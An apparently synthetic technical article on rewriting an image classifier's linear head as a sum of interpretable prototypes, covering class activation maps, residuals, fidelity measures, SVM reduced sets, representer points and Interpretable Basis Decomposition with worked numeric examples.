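# Decomposing a Linear Classifier Head into Interpretable Prototypes

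## Linear heads, prototypes and how a decomposition is judged

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as bird species or kinds of room. Most are neural networks, and most of those have two parts. A large backbone turns the picture into a list of numbers called the feature vector. A small final layer, the linear head, has a learned list of weights for each class. It multiplies each number in the feature vector by the corresponding weight and adds up the products to get the class's score, or logit. The classifier predicts the class with the highest logit.

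The head is the simplest part of the network, and its weights are easy to print but hard to interpret, because each class weight vector often holds 512 or 2,048 numbers. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to rewrite each class weight vector as a weighted sum of a few vectors called prototypes. Each prototype represents something a person can recognise: a training image, an object part such as a wing, a labelled concept such as "sofa", or a written phrase. If the weights for "living room" break down into wall, sofa and table prototypes, a person can judge whether the classifier has sensible grounds for its answer.

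A sum of recognisable pieces rarely equals the original weights. The easiest way to make them match is to alter the pieces, but an altered piece may no longer represent the wing or the sofa it came from. The main question about all of these methods is whether the pieces keep their meaning when they have to reproduce the original weights.

### From a picture to a score, and back to a heatmap

The last layers of a typical backbone produce a grid of R positions. Each position corresponds roughly to one region of the picture and has its own local feature vector of D numbers. The network averages these local vectors, h₁ to h_R, number by number into the single feature vector z. For a class with weight vector w, the logit is the dot product w·z, which multiplies each number in w by the corresponding number in z and adds up the results. Many heads also add a constant for each class, the bias, which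 does not depend on the picture and is not used below. Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, list ResNet, DenseNet, GoogLeNet and EfficientNet among the networks that average the local vectors and then apply a linear layer.

Averaging and taking a dot product both consist only of multiplications by fixed numbers and additions, so their order does not matter:

w·z = w·(average of h₁ … h_R) = average of (w·h₁ … w·h_R)

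The right-hand side contains one score per grid position, and the average of these scores is exactly the logit. Arranging the scores on the grid and enlarging it to the size of the picture gives a heatmap of how much each position contributes to the logit. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced this heatmap in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* and called it a class activation map. It highlighted the head in a picture of a hen and the plates in a picture of a barbell.

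The grid is coarse, with only 7×7 positions in GoogLeNet. When Zhou and colleagues removed some of the network's last layers to get a 14×14 grid, the error in locating objects on ImageNet (a standard collection of labelled photographs) fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, but the classification error rose from 11.3% to 13.2%. Both errors are counted over the five top-scoring classes. A bright cell marks where a contribution joins the average, but the pixels responsible may lie partly outside the cell, because each local vector depends on a wider patch of the picture.

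The swap works for any vector q with D numbers, not just the class weight vector w. The scores q·h form a map whose average is q·z. A prototype for "sofa" therefore has its own heatmap, computed from the same grid. If several vectors add up to w, their heatmaps add up to the class heatmap, so a decomposition of the weights can be shown on a picture.

Vision transformers cut the picture into patches, but many of them feed the head one extra vector, the class token, instead of an average over patches. One can still decompose the weights of such a head, but the heatmaps no longer average to the logit. Feeding the head averaged patches makes them do so again, but can lower accuracy. For one transformer on ImageNet, *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (Tan, Zhou and Chen, 2024) reports 76.3% accuracy with averaged features and 80.7% with the class token.

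### Writing the weights as a sum

Suppose there are k components q₁ to q_k, each a vector in the same D-dimensional space as w. The decomposition is

w = s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + … + s_kq_k + r

where the coefficients s are ordinary numbers and the residual r is whatever the components leave over. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, posed the choice of coefficients as a least-squares problem: pick the s that make r as short as possible. The solution has a simple geometric picture. All the sums one can build from the components form a flat subspace, like a sheet of paper in a room, and the best sum is the point of the sheet directly below w. In other words, the fit is the projection of w onto the subspace. With the components as the columns of a matrix C, the coefficients are s = C⁺w, where C⁺ is the pseudoinverse, a generalised inverse that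 exists for every matrix.

At the solution, r is perpendicular to every component, because otherwise a small change in some coefficient would shorten r. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of w is therefore the squared length of the fit plus the squared length of r.

Multiplying both sides of the decomposition with z splits the logit in the same way:

w·z = s₁(q₁·z) + … + s_k(q_k·z) + r·z

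Each term is one component's contribution to this prediction, and r·z is the residual, the part not assigned to any named component. For one living-room photograph in the 2018 work, the "wall" component contributed 24.8% of the score, "sofa" 9.3% and "table" 6.25%, with 40.2% left in the residual. The terms sum exactly to the logit when the residual is included, and only approximate it otherwise.

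Most methods also require the coefficients to be non-negative, since a negative amount of "sofa" is hard to interpret, and allow only a few components per class. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) write the problem with these restrictions in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*. The restricted fit is no longer a plain projection, and its residual is at least as long as the least-squares residual.

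### A worked example

A three-dimensional example can show most of what can go wrong. Let the class weight vector be w = (3, 2, 2), and let the two components be p₁ = (1, 1, 0) for "wing" and p₂ = (0, 1, 1) for "beak". The least-squares conditions are 2s₁ + s₂ = 5 and s₁ + 2s₂ = 4, which give s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1. The fit is 2p₁ + p₂ = (2, 3, 1), and the residual is r = (1, −1, 1). The residual has length √3, which is 42% of the length of w, √17.

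Suppose a picture has a grid of only two positions, with local vectors (2, 0, 0) on the left and (0, 0, 2) on the right. Their average is z = (1, 0, 1).

| Vector | Score on the left | Score on the right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| w, the whole class | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 2p₁, "wing" | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| p₂, "beak" | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| r, the residual | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The three component rows add up to the class row in every column. Rebuilding the head from the two named components and discarding r lowers the logit from 5 to 3. Suppose a rival class has weights (2, 4, 2), which give it a logit of 4 on this picture. The original classifier chooses the first class, but the rebuilt one chooses the rival. Decomposing the rival too does not help, because (2, 4, 2) is exactly 2p₁ + 2p₂, so its logit stays at 4.

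For a picture with z = (1, 1, 0), the first class has a logit of 5 and the rival has a logit of 6 with both the full and the rebuilt weights, so the rival wins either way. The residual is as long as before, but here it has no effect.

The error in the logit is the dot product r·z, which equals 2 for z = (1, 0, 1) and 0 for z = (1, 1, 0). The length of r alone therefore does not determine how accurate the rebuilt classifier will be. A long residual does no harm if the features of real pictures hardly vary along its direction. Whether a prediction changes depends on how the difference between the errors of the two leading classes compares with the gap between their logits, so even a short residual can change it when the classes are nearly tied.

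### Decomposing weights, decomposing features, training a new head

Three different operations go by similar names in this literature, and a good accuracy figure means something different for each.

The method described so far decomposes the weights. Each class has one set of coefficients for all pictures, and the original model is unchanged.

Decomposing the features means writing z, or each local vector h, as a sum of components. The coefficients then change from picture to picture, and non-negative matrix factorisation (approximating a table of non-negative numbers as a product of two smaller non-negative tables) is a common tool for finding the components. In the worked example, the least-squares fit to z = (1, 0, 1) is ⅓p₁ + ⅓p₂. The original weights give this fitted vector a logit of 3, the same logit that the rebuilt weights gave to the original z. The two logits always match because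 projecting the weights onto a subspace gives the same dot product as projecting the features onto it. However, the two methods can divide the same score differently among the same prototypes. Here, decomposing the weights assigns 2 to "wing" and 1 to "beak", while decomposing the features assigns 5/3 and 4/3.

Training a new head discards w. *ProtoQuant* (2026) freezes the backbone and trains an interpretable head to replace the old one, and Boubekki and Clemmensen replace the old weights with cluster centres. A concept bottleneck model usually has a new head too. It scores the picture on a list of concepts, and a linear layer trained on those scores predicts the class. A new head may be as accurate as the old one but classify pictures for different reasons. Interpreting it therefore explains the new head, and is evidence about the original classifier only to the extent that the two behave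 alike.

### Three measures

Zhou and colleagues wrote in 2018 that an explanation should be faithful to how the network operates and simple enough for a person to understand. For a decomposed head, it helps to split faithfulness into weight fidelity and recovered accuracy, and to measure both alongside the interpretability of each component.

Weight fidelity is how closely the sum of the components matches w, and it can be computed from the vectors alone, without pictures. The same fit can look better or worse depending on the formula. In the worked example, the residual has 42% of the length of w but only 18% of its squared length (3 out of 17), and the cosine of the angle between w and the fit is 0.91. Figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same formula.

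Recovered accuracy is the test accuracy of the classifier after its head is rebuilt from the components alone. Yeh and colleagues describe a related quantity, the completeness score, which is based on the highest accuracy a classifier can reach from the concept scores. The completeness score is this accuracy minus the accuracy of random guessing, divided by the original model's accuracy minus the accuracy of random guessing. A score of 1 means the concepts suffice to match the original model's accuracy, and 0 means they are no better than guessing.

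Accuracy is the share of pictures on which a classifier predicts the correct label, while agreement is the share on which it predicts the same class as the original classifier. A rebuilt head can match the original's accuracy without always agreeing with it, because it may correct some of the original's mistakes and make as many new ones. Two accurate classifiers will also agree often even if they work differently. If one is right on 95% of pictures and another on 90%, both are right, and therefore agree, on at least 85%. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), which studies small networks trained to imitate larger ones, controls for this by training a second imitator on an independent teacher and checking whether it agrees with the first teacher as often as the first imitator does. If it does, the agreement comes from general competence and is little evidence of imitation.

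Agreement also depends on which pictures are used. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) defines fidelity as the average squared difference between the outputs of the explanation and of the model over a stated distribution of inputs. For a decomposed head, the corresponding quantity is the average of (r·z)², which changes with the pictures. *AtomEx* (2026) explains vision transformers with simple scorecards, which follow the original model well when the task is to tell a class from the rest of ImageNet. But when the pictures come from the five classes whose weight vectors lie closest to that of the class in question, the scorecards accept many that the original model rejects. Near neighbours are also the natural stress test for a decomposition, because their logits are close and a small r·z is enough to reverse their order.

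An explanation can also mislead if the prediction is computed from many components but the user sees only a few. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, tested this on CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species. They took several concept bottleneck models, kept only the five largest weights for each class, and counted how many predictions changed. With three earlier methods, 49%, 81% and 98% of predictions changed. With their own model, which they had trained to use about five concepts per class, 0.12% did. A list of the top five reasons can therefore leave out most of what determined the prediction, and the omitted terms act as an unreported residual.

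The interpretability of each component is the hardest of the three to measure, because it can't be computed from w and r. Researchers ask people to rate the explanations, test a concept vector as a detector on held-out labelled images, or check whether its heatmap falls on the same object part across images. Any test has to use the component as it appears in the sum, because changing a prototype can change its heatmap. Multiplying the prototype by a positive number leaves the heatmap's pattern unchanged, but a negative coefficient swaps bright and dark, and adding another vector can change the pattern entirely.

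### Why an exact fit proves little

A decomposition can have good weight fidelity and good accuracy even if its components are the wrong ones. The weighted sums of k independent components in D dimensions fill a subspace of dimension k. If k is smaller than D, a learned weight vector w will generally lie outside that subspace, which leaves a residual. If k equals D, the subspace is the whole space, and least squares fits every w with no residual. Any D independent vectors give this exact fit, whatever they stand for, including random ones.

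Suppose the worked example gains a third vector, p₃ = (0, 0, 1), which stands for nothing in particular. Now w = 3p₁ − p₂ + 3p₃ exactly, with no residual. But "beak", which counted in favour of the class with coefficient 1, now counts against it with coefficient −1, although neither w nor p₂ has changed. When components overlap, the coefficient of each depends on all the others. Requiring non-negative coefficients prevents this sign change, but the best fit is then 2.5p₁ + 2p₃, which drops "beak" entirely and leaves a residual 17% as long as w.

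Srivastava and colleagues proved a version of the dimension fact for logits. Take k random directions in a D-dimensional feature space and fit a linear classifier's score as well as possible from the dot products with those directions. The expected squared error is then at most

λ · (1 − k/D) · ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖ is the length of w and λ is the variance of the features along the direction in which they vary most. The factor in the middle has a plain origin. A random k-dimensional subspace contains, on average, a share k/D of the squared length of any fixed vector, so 1 − k/D is the share left over. The bound falls in a straight line as k grows and reaches zero at k = D.

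Real classifiers can do well long before that point. In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) used CLIP, a model that maps pictures and texts into one shared 512-dimensional vector space. They drew random phrases from a dictionary, scored each picture by its similarity to every phrase, and trained a linear layer on the scores. With 64 random phrases, accuracy was 90% on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The span of 64 truly random directions would contain, on average, only an eighth of the squared length of a class weight vector. Wang and Paschke also compared random phrases with the same number of meaningful ones, which the method LaBo had selected from a language model's output.

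| Dataset | Phrases | Random phrases | Meaningful phrases (LaBo) | Ordinary linear head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 89.2% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 68.5% | 71.0% | 77.5% |
| UCF-101 (human actions) | 202 | 79.2% | 84.6% | 95.0% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 400 | 52.2% | 65.1% | 71.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 400 | 68.8% | 69.9% | 75.3% |

Using meaningful phrases instead of random ones improves accuracy by a large margin only on the bird dataset. On TinyImageNet the gain is about one percentage point. The random phrases on CIFAR-10 would have a completeness score of about 0.94 under the formula of Yeh and colleagues. These layers are newly trained, not decompositions of an existing head, but a decomposition's accuracy should also be compared with that of a random set of the same size before it counts as evidence for the components.

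Comparing against random directions is more informative when each class uses few components. When Srivastava and colleagues limited each class to about five concepts, with CLIP features, random directions reached 18% accuracy on ImageNet and their own concepts reached 60%. But random directions can still do well under this limit. On birds, with a different type of network, they reached 69%, while an established method with named concepts reached 54%. This is probably partly because training could choose the five directions for each class from a pool of 512, which leaves a lot of freedom even when the final list is short.

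Another way to get an exact fit, with any number of components, is to split the residual into pieces and add them to the existing components, as Tan and colleagues do. In the worked example, adding all of r to 2p₁ gives (3, 1, 1), and (3, 1, 1) + p₂ = (3, 2, 2). Weight fidelity is perfect and every prediction is unchanged. But on a picture with z = (0, 0, 1), the original "wing" prototype scores 0 and the adjusted one scores 1. The prototype has become sensitive to a feature unrelated to wings, and this change can't be detected from the weights or the accuracy.

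## Training examples as components, up to 2018

A training image is a convenient component, because anyone can look at it and see what it shows. Some classifiers consist of training examples from the start. A support vector machine, a two-class method from the 1990s, maps each input x to a vector φ(x) in a space with very many dimensions and separates the classes there with a flat boundary. The weight vector perpendicular to that boundary is always a sum over training examples:

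w = a₁y₁φ(x₁) + … + aₘyₘφ(xₘ)

Each y is +1 or −1, depending on the example's class, and each a is a positive number learned in training. The examples in the sum are the support vectors, which lie close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it. Deleting all the other training data and training again would give the same boundary. Schölkopf, Burges and Vapnik found in 1995 that three types of classifier for handwritten digits relied on strongly overlapping sets of support vectors, which made up about 4% of the data.

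### Fewer vectors that are no longer examples

To score a new input, the machine compares it with every support vector. The comparison uses a kernel, a function that computes the dot product of φ(x) and φ(xⱼ) directly from the inputs. Since each support vector costs one comparison, a long sum makes a slow classifier. In 1996 Burges proposed replacing it with a shorter sum over K new vectors v₁ to v_K, the "reduced set", which minimises

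ρ = ‖w − (g₁φ(v₁) + … + g_Kφ(v_K))‖

This is the length of the residual, and for fixed v, least squares gives the best coefficients g. But the search also changes the vectors v, which can become any image.

In *Improving the Accuracy and Speed of Support Vector Machines*, Burges and Schölkopf trained one machine per digit on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test digits. They made four copies of each machine's support vectors, shifted one pixel up, down, left or right, and trained a second machine for each digit on these copies alone. This improved accuracy but more than doubled the number of terms in each machine's sum. They then compressed the new machines fiftyfold.

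| Classifier | Vectors, all ten digits | Test error | Errors on "7 or not 7" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19,523 | 1.4% | 43 |
| Trained on shifted copies | 44,444 | 1.0% | 39 |
| Reduced set | 890 | 1.1% | 57 |

The compressed classifier needed 22 times fewer multiplications and additions than the original and made fewer mistakes overall, although the machine for the digit 7 got clearly worse. Part of the recovery came from resetting each machine's cut-off score on the training data, which reduced the errors for the digit 1 from 24 to 12.

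In this early case, the fit left a large residual but did little harm to accuracy. Over the first five digits, the search reduced ρ² by a factor of only 2.4 on average before progress became too slow. Burges and Schölkopf called the good results "striking" given the poor fit.

The components lost their meaning, because the reduced vectors are not training samples. In *Compressed Support Vector Machines*, Xu, Gardner and colleagues (2015) compared keeping real examples with moving them. On an artificial problem with 80 support vectors, they first selected the best 8 and fitted new coefficients, which approximated the boundary poorly. When they let the same 8 vectors move, the boundary came very close to the original. On six real datasets, moved vectors did better than selected ones and kept nearly the full accuracy with about a tenth of the original number. *Model Reuse with Reduced Kernel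 Mean Embedding Specification* (2020) uses constructed vectors to summarise a dataset because, unlike selected ones, they do not expose the raw examples.

Some sums can be shortened without error and without changing the remaining examples. If one support vector's φ is a weighted sum of the others', dropping it and redistributing its coefficient among them leaves every score unchanged. Downs, Gates and Masters (2001), in *Exact Simplification of Support Vector Solutions*, used this method to cut a classifier for a diabetes dataset from 100 support vectors to 8. But they noted that the choice of which vectors to drop is not unique. Two exact simplifications of the same classifier can therefore keep different examples, and an example's coefficient can change sign. Writing the classifier as an exact sum over real examples thus doesn't determine which examples it "relies on".

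### The representer theorem for a network's head

A neural network's head does not come with a sum over examples, but under one condition it equals such a sum. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, proved this for heads trained with an L2 penalty, which adds the squared length of the weights to the quantity that training minimises. In the notation used so far, let zᵢ be the feature vector of training image i, let w_c be the weight vector of class c, and let ℓᵢ_c = w_c·zᵢ be the image's logit for that class. With n training images and a loss Lᵢ for each, training minimises

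(1/n) · (L₁ + … + Lₙ) + λ · (sum of ‖w_c‖² over all classes)

where λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. The proof takes four steps.

1. At a stationary point, the derivative with respect to w_c is zero: (1/n) Σᵢ ∂Lᵢ/∂w_c + 2λw_c = 0.
2. The loss Lᵢ depends on w_c only through the logit ℓᵢ_c = w_c·zᵢ, whose derivative with respect to w_c is zᵢ. By the chain rule, ∂Lᵢ/∂w_c = (∂Lᵢ/∂ℓᵢ_c) zᵢ.
3. Substituting this and solving for w_c gives w_c = Σᵢ αᵢ_c zᵢ, with αᵢ_c = −(1/(2λn)) ∂Lᵢ/∂ℓᵢ_c.
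4. Taking the dot product with the features z of a new image gives its logit, w_c·z = Σᵢ αᵢ_c (zᵢ·z).

The equality holds exactly, with any backbone, at any point where the derivative of the training objective with respect to the head is zero, even if a better solution exists. Each training image contributes its weight α, which is the same for every new image, multiplied by its similarity zᵢ·z to the new image.

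The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, makes the weights easy to read. Its derivative with respect to a logit is the predicted probability minus the target, so

αᵢ_c = (tᵢ_c − pᵢ_c) / (2λn)

where pᵢ_c is the probability the model gives to class c, and tᵢ_c is 1 if the image has label c and 0 otherwise. Images of the class get positive weights and all other images get negative ones. Yeh and colleagues call them excitatory and inhibitory: resembling an excitatory image raises the logit, and resembling an inhibitory one lowers it. The size of the weight measures how badly the model fits the image. With n = 50,000 and λ = 0.001, an image whose correct class gets a probability of 90% has weight 0.001 in that class, and one that gets 99.9% has a weight a hundred times smaller.

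### Refitting a head that had no penalty

Many networks have no such penalty on the head, and the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that final layers rarely reach a stationary point in ordinary training. In these cases, Yeh and colleagues freeze the backbone and refit the head with the penalty, using the original network's predicted probabilities for each training image as the target instead of its label. They start from the original weights and run a precise optimiser until the derivative is close to zero. With a smaller λ, the refitted head can match the original network more closely but may take longer to converge.

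The theorem describes the refitted head, which cannot be an exact copy of the original. The target t in the formula for α is now the original network's probability, so each α is the refitted head's error in imitating that probability on one image, divided by 2λn. If the refitted head reproduced every probability exactly, every α would be zero, and so would the head. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) warned that the explanation may therefore be unfaithful to the original model. In *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*, Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021) also list disagreement between the two networks as a main drawback. They instead keep the original head and use a first-order approximation to estimate how far it is from a stationary point, which leads to a different formula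 for α.

Yeh and colleagues checked how large the disagreement is in practice, using VGG-16, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10. With λ = 0.001, the refit and the decomposition took less than a minute. The correlation between the network's actual output probabilities and those computed from the sum was almost 1 on both training and test images.

This shows that the algebra works on a real network and that the optimiser gets close enough to a stationary point. It is weaker evidence of agreement on difficult images, because most of the plotted probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and a correlation over such points stays high as long as the confident predictions match. The check also used the full sum over the training set, so it doesn't show whether a few images would be enough.

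### What the weighted examples reveal

Yeh and colleagues' main quantitative test was label repair. They took the automobile and horse images from CIFAR-10, flipped 40% of the training labels and trained a logistic regression, which reached a test accuracy of only 0.55. A simulated user then inspected training images in order of |α| for their given label, corrected the wrong labels and retrained the model. With this order, the user found about as many flipped labels as with influence functions, an older method that estimates how the loss would change if a training example were removed, and the retrained model had higher test accuracy. Both methods beat a random order.

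For an image's own label, |α| is (1 − p)/(2λn), so sorting by |α| is the same as sorting by training loss. The design therefore doesn't test the similarity zᵢ·z, which links a training image to a new prediction. In *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) raise the related objection that the task measures a training example's influence on itself, while users want to know its influence on other predictions.

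The result also depends on the model. Garima and colleagues changed 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels to the most plausible wrong class and trained a deep network, ResNet-56. The first fifth of the ranking by representer weights contained less than half of the wrong labels, while the first fifth of the ranking by their own method, TracIn, contained more than 80%. Representer weights probably did worse because the network had memorised the errors. It reached 99.6% accuracy on the corrupted training set, so by the end of training many wrongly labelled images had a low loss and a small α. TracIn adds up the effect of each example over saved stages of training, including stages before the network had learned the wrong labels.

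Yeh and colleagues came closer to explaining predictions in a case study of a ResNet-50 trained to recognise animals. The network misclassified 15 of 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the strongest inhibitory examples included the same four training images, which showed antelopes alongside other animals and had labels such as "zebra" or "elephant". The researchers suggest that the network learned from these labels to suppress "antelope" when a small antelope appears with something larger.

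This finding about the data is specific and plausible, and a list of weights would not have revealed it. But the same four images may also rank high for the 166 antelopes that the network classified correctly, in which case they would not explain the mistakes. Removing the four images and retraining the network would be a more direct test.

*Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) reports that with a small λ, such as the suggested 0.003, two random images with the same predicted label often shared more than 70% of their selected training images. The weights α then probably outweigh the similarities, so the same badly fitted images keep coming up. The 2022 survey also reports that the top-ranked examples are nearly identical for all test images of a class. Such an explanation describes the class more than the individual prediction.

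The method is much faster than influence functions. On CIFAR-10, it scored all training images for one test image in 0.1 seconds, after a single refit of 7 seconds, while influence functions took 267 seconds. Because the decomposition is a sum, it can also divide a heatmap among the training images. Yeh and colleagues did this with the sensitivity map of a zebra photograph, which marks the pixels that most affect the logit. The part belonging to a training image with a clear view of the face was concentrated on the face, while other parts covered more of the background.

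### An exact sum of 50,000 terms

The representer decomposition of a head trained on CIFAR-10 has one term for each of the 50,000 training images, and every class weight vector uses all of them. The sum is exact but too long for a person to read. Other exact sums exist, since any 512 linearly independent training features span a 512-dimensional feature space. Unlike the weights in an arbitrary exact sum, the representer weights are linked to the training loss.

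The sum is hard to shorten because its terms have opposite signs. In many networks the features are never negative, so the similarities zᵢ·z are all positive or zero, and each nonzero term has the same sign as its α. If the head also has an unpenalized bias, the weights α for each class add up to zero. (Burges and Schölkopf noted the same balance in support vector machines and compared it to forces on a sheet that cancel out.) The class weight vector is then a multiple of the difference between two weighted averages, one over images with positive weights and one over those with negative weights, so whatever the two groups have in common cancels out.

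Suppose there are two features. The first is 10 in every image, and the second is 1 in images of the class and 0 elsewhere. Let two images of the class have weight 1 each, and four other images have weight −½ each. The full sum is 2·(10, 1) − 2·(10, 0) = (0, 2), so the first feature does not affect the score. Keeping only the two largest terms gives (20, 2). A new image of the class then scores 202 instead of 2, and an image from outside it scores 200 instead of 0. With a cut-off of 1, the shortened classifier accepts every image. Moving the cut-off to 201 would fix this, but not if the first feature varied between 9 and 11 from image to image, because that variation would shift the score by up to 40.

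In the experiments described here, Yeh and colleagues do not measure how accurate the sum remains when only its largest terms are kept. The nearest evidence comes from support vector machines, whose sums already have far fewer terms. Downs and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Syed and colleagues in which discarding even a small proportion of the support vectors could severely reduce accuracy on new data. The 8 real examples that Xu and colleagues selected also gave a poor boundary, even with newly chosen coefficients. Showing a user the top three excitatory and inhibitory images, as Yeh and colleagues do, therefore illustrates the sum but does not account for the prediction.

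Another criticism is that the method covers only the last layer. The 2022 survey points to attacks on training data that are visible only in a network's first layer, and *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers* (2023) extends the approach to the gradients of all layers. For language models, *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) argues that opposing contributions cancel in later layers and make influence estimates too high, while *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) proves that including weights with strong cancellation can improve the estimates. This dispute is about which examples shaped the whole network, so it matters less for the narrower question of what the head computes from its features.

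### Other penalties change the components

The L2 penalty is what makes the components plain training features. Tsai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High-dimensional Models*, extended the theorem to other penalties, including L1, which adds up the absolute values of the weights and drives many of them to zero. For a model with a single weight vector w, the result is

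w = Σᵢ αᵢ (|w| ⊙ zᵢ), with αᵢ = −(1/(λn)) ∂Lᵢ/∂ℓᵢ

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. The derivative of the L1 penalty is the sign of each non-zero weight, and multiplying the sign by |w| gives back w. Each training image now enters only through the features that the model uses, which makes the similarities more relevant to the prediction. But the component is no longer the image's own feature vector. It is a version rescaled by the weights that it is supposed to explain, so two models would turn the same image into two different components.

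Tsai and colleagues found two valid ways to rescale the examples for the nuclear norm, a penalty that favours simple weight matrices and suits recommender systems. Both reproduce the model exactly, but they can assign different importance to the same training example. Tsai and colleagues suggest averaging the two.

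## Labelled visual concepts as components, 2018 to 2023

The exact sum over training images has tens of thousands of terms. In 2018, Zhou and colleagues introduced Interpretable Basis Decomposition (IBD), which approximates each class weight vector as a sum of only a few vectors for labelled objects and parts, such as "sofa" or "hedge", and reports the rest as a residual. People fix the labels in advance, so nobody has to guess afterwards what a component stands for.

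### A detector for each of 660 concepts

The labels come from Broden, a collection of photographs in which people have outlined and named what they see. Zhou and colleagues used its objects and object parts and dropped every concept with fewer than ten images. This left 660 concepts in 30,000 images.

Zhou and colleagues trained a linear detector for each concept on the classifier's local feature vectors h. They shrank each outline to the size of the grid, so that every grid position had a yes-or-no label for every concept. The detector computes v·h + b and converts it to a probability that the concept is present at that position. They trained each detector separately because one position can contain several concepts. Training used 20 negative examples for every positive one and five rounds of hard negative mining, which looks for the most informative negatives.

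The detectors' quality depends on the network that supplies the features. Zhou and colleagues compared networks trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs. The detectors' mean average precision (1 is perfect) was 0.625 with AlexNet, 0.691 with VGG16, 0.784 with ResNet18 and 0.804 with ResNet50.

The length of v depends on how the training went, so the method centres and normalises it:

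q = (v − v̄) / ‖v − v̄‖

Dividing by the length leaves the pattern of the heatmap unchanged, but subtracting the mean v̄ may change it. The notation suggests that v̄ is the average of the numbers in v. If so, v = (3, 1) has mean 2 and becomes (1, −1)/√2. The original detector gives a score of 16 to a position with features (4, 4) and 12 to one with (4, 0). The new detector gives them 0 and 2.8, which reverses their order. The change is slight if the numbers in v average close to zero. But the precision figures describe the detectors v, not the vectors q used in the decomposition.

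In their 2022 review, Yeh and colleagues point out that concept activation vectors, another method from 2018, turn examples into a vector in the same way. That method rates a concept by the share of a class's images whose logit rises when the features move slightly in the concept's direction. At a linear head this rating is uninformative, because the logit changes in proportion to w·q for every image and the share is therefore either 0 or 1. Decomposing w instead gives each concept a graded coefficient.

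### Choosing concepts for a class

IBD builds the list of concepts for a class greedily, starting from an empty list. At each step, it tries adding each concept in the dictionary, refits all the coefficients, which must stay positive, and keeps the concept that leaves the shortest residual.

The concepts listed for a class depend on what else the dictionary contains. In the earlier worked example, with w = (3, 2, 2), the search selects "wing", (1, 1, 0), first and "beak", (0, 1, 1), second. The squared length of the residual falls from 17 to 4.5 and then to 3. If the dictionary also contains the meaningless vector (0, 0, 1), the search selects that vector second, because it reduces the squared length to 0.5, and "beak" never enters the list.

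For one photograph that the classifier labelled "topiary garden", the contributions to the score were:

| Component | Share of the score |
|---|---|
| hedge | 20.99% |
| palm | 7.57% |
| tail | 6.60% |
| brush | 5.72% |
| sculpture | 5.17% |
| sheep | 4.53% |
| flower | 3.44% |
| residual | 45.97% |

A person would expect hedge, sculpture and flower. Tail and sheep make sense if the classifier has learned that such gardens contain bushes clipped into animals. They could also be vectors that happen to shorten the residual, and the percentages don't distinguish between the two explanations.

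Comparing networks was one of the method's main uses. All the networks that Zhou and colleagues examined relied on "shoe" for the class "shoe shop", but VGG16 also used "boot" and "price tag", while AlexNet used "glass" and "check-in-desk". ResNet18 and VGG16 both misclassified a recreation room with playing cards on a table. ResNet18 predicted "art school", with contributions from "hand", "paper" and "drawing", and VGG16 predicted "cafeteria", with contributions from "table", "chair" and "map". "Airplane" also contributed to VGG16's correct classification of a crosswalk, which suggested to Zhou and colleagues that the network may be right for the wrong reasons.

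Some networks have several layers after the last grid, so they have no single weight vector to decompose. For these networks, the method decomposes the gradient of the class score instead. Both the gradient and the concepts change from picture to picture.

### What a residual of 65.9% means

For ResNet50 on scene photographs, Zhou and colleagues report a mean residual of 65.9%, and they conclude that most of the network's behaviour lies outside the explained concepts. They give no formula for the percentage. It could be one of three quantities:

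| Possible meaning of 65.9% | What the named concepts would account for |
|---|---|
| Share of the class score, r·z divided by w·z | about 34% of the score |
| Length of r divided by the length of w | about 57% of the squared length of w |
| Squared length of r divided by that of w | about 34% of the squared length of w |

The 65.9% is most likely a share of the score, because the paper's percentages for single pictures are shares of the score. The eight figures for the topiary garden add up to 99.99%, which the lengths of overlapping vectors generally would not. On the other hand, Zhou and colleagues call the 65.9% the "magnitude" of the residual and describe the unexplained behaviour as "orthogonal", which would suit a length. If it is a share of the score, both of their worked illustrations have smaller residuals than is typical, at 40.2% for the living room and 45.97% for the topiary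 garden.

The 65.9% figure is also hard to judge without the number of concepts per class, which the paper does not give. ResNet50's feature vectors have 2,048 numbers. Seven random directions, matching the number of named concepts for the topiary garden, would on average leave 99.7% of the squared length of w unexplained. All 660 directions of a random dictionary would leave 68%. If 65.9% is a share of the squared length, it is far better than chance for a handful of concepts but about the same as chance for the whole dictionary.

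None of the three quantities determines how many predictions the named concepts could reproduce. Adding the same vector to every class weight vector shifts all logits equally, so it changes no prediction. If the residuals were mostly such a shared vector, a head rebuilt without them would lose almost no accuracy. But the rebuilt head would confuse a living room with a hotel lobby if the residuals contained what separates the two. Zhou and colleagues do not report the rebuilt head's accuracy or its agreement with the original, so either case is possible.

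### What the crowdworkers judged

Zhou and colleagues evaluated their explanations in two studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Workers saw two explanations of the same prediction, one from "Robot A" and one from "Robot B", and rated on a five-point scale which robot was more reasonable. Each explanation had at most four heatmaps, simplified to masks of the brightest 20% of pixels, and each mask could have a concept name.

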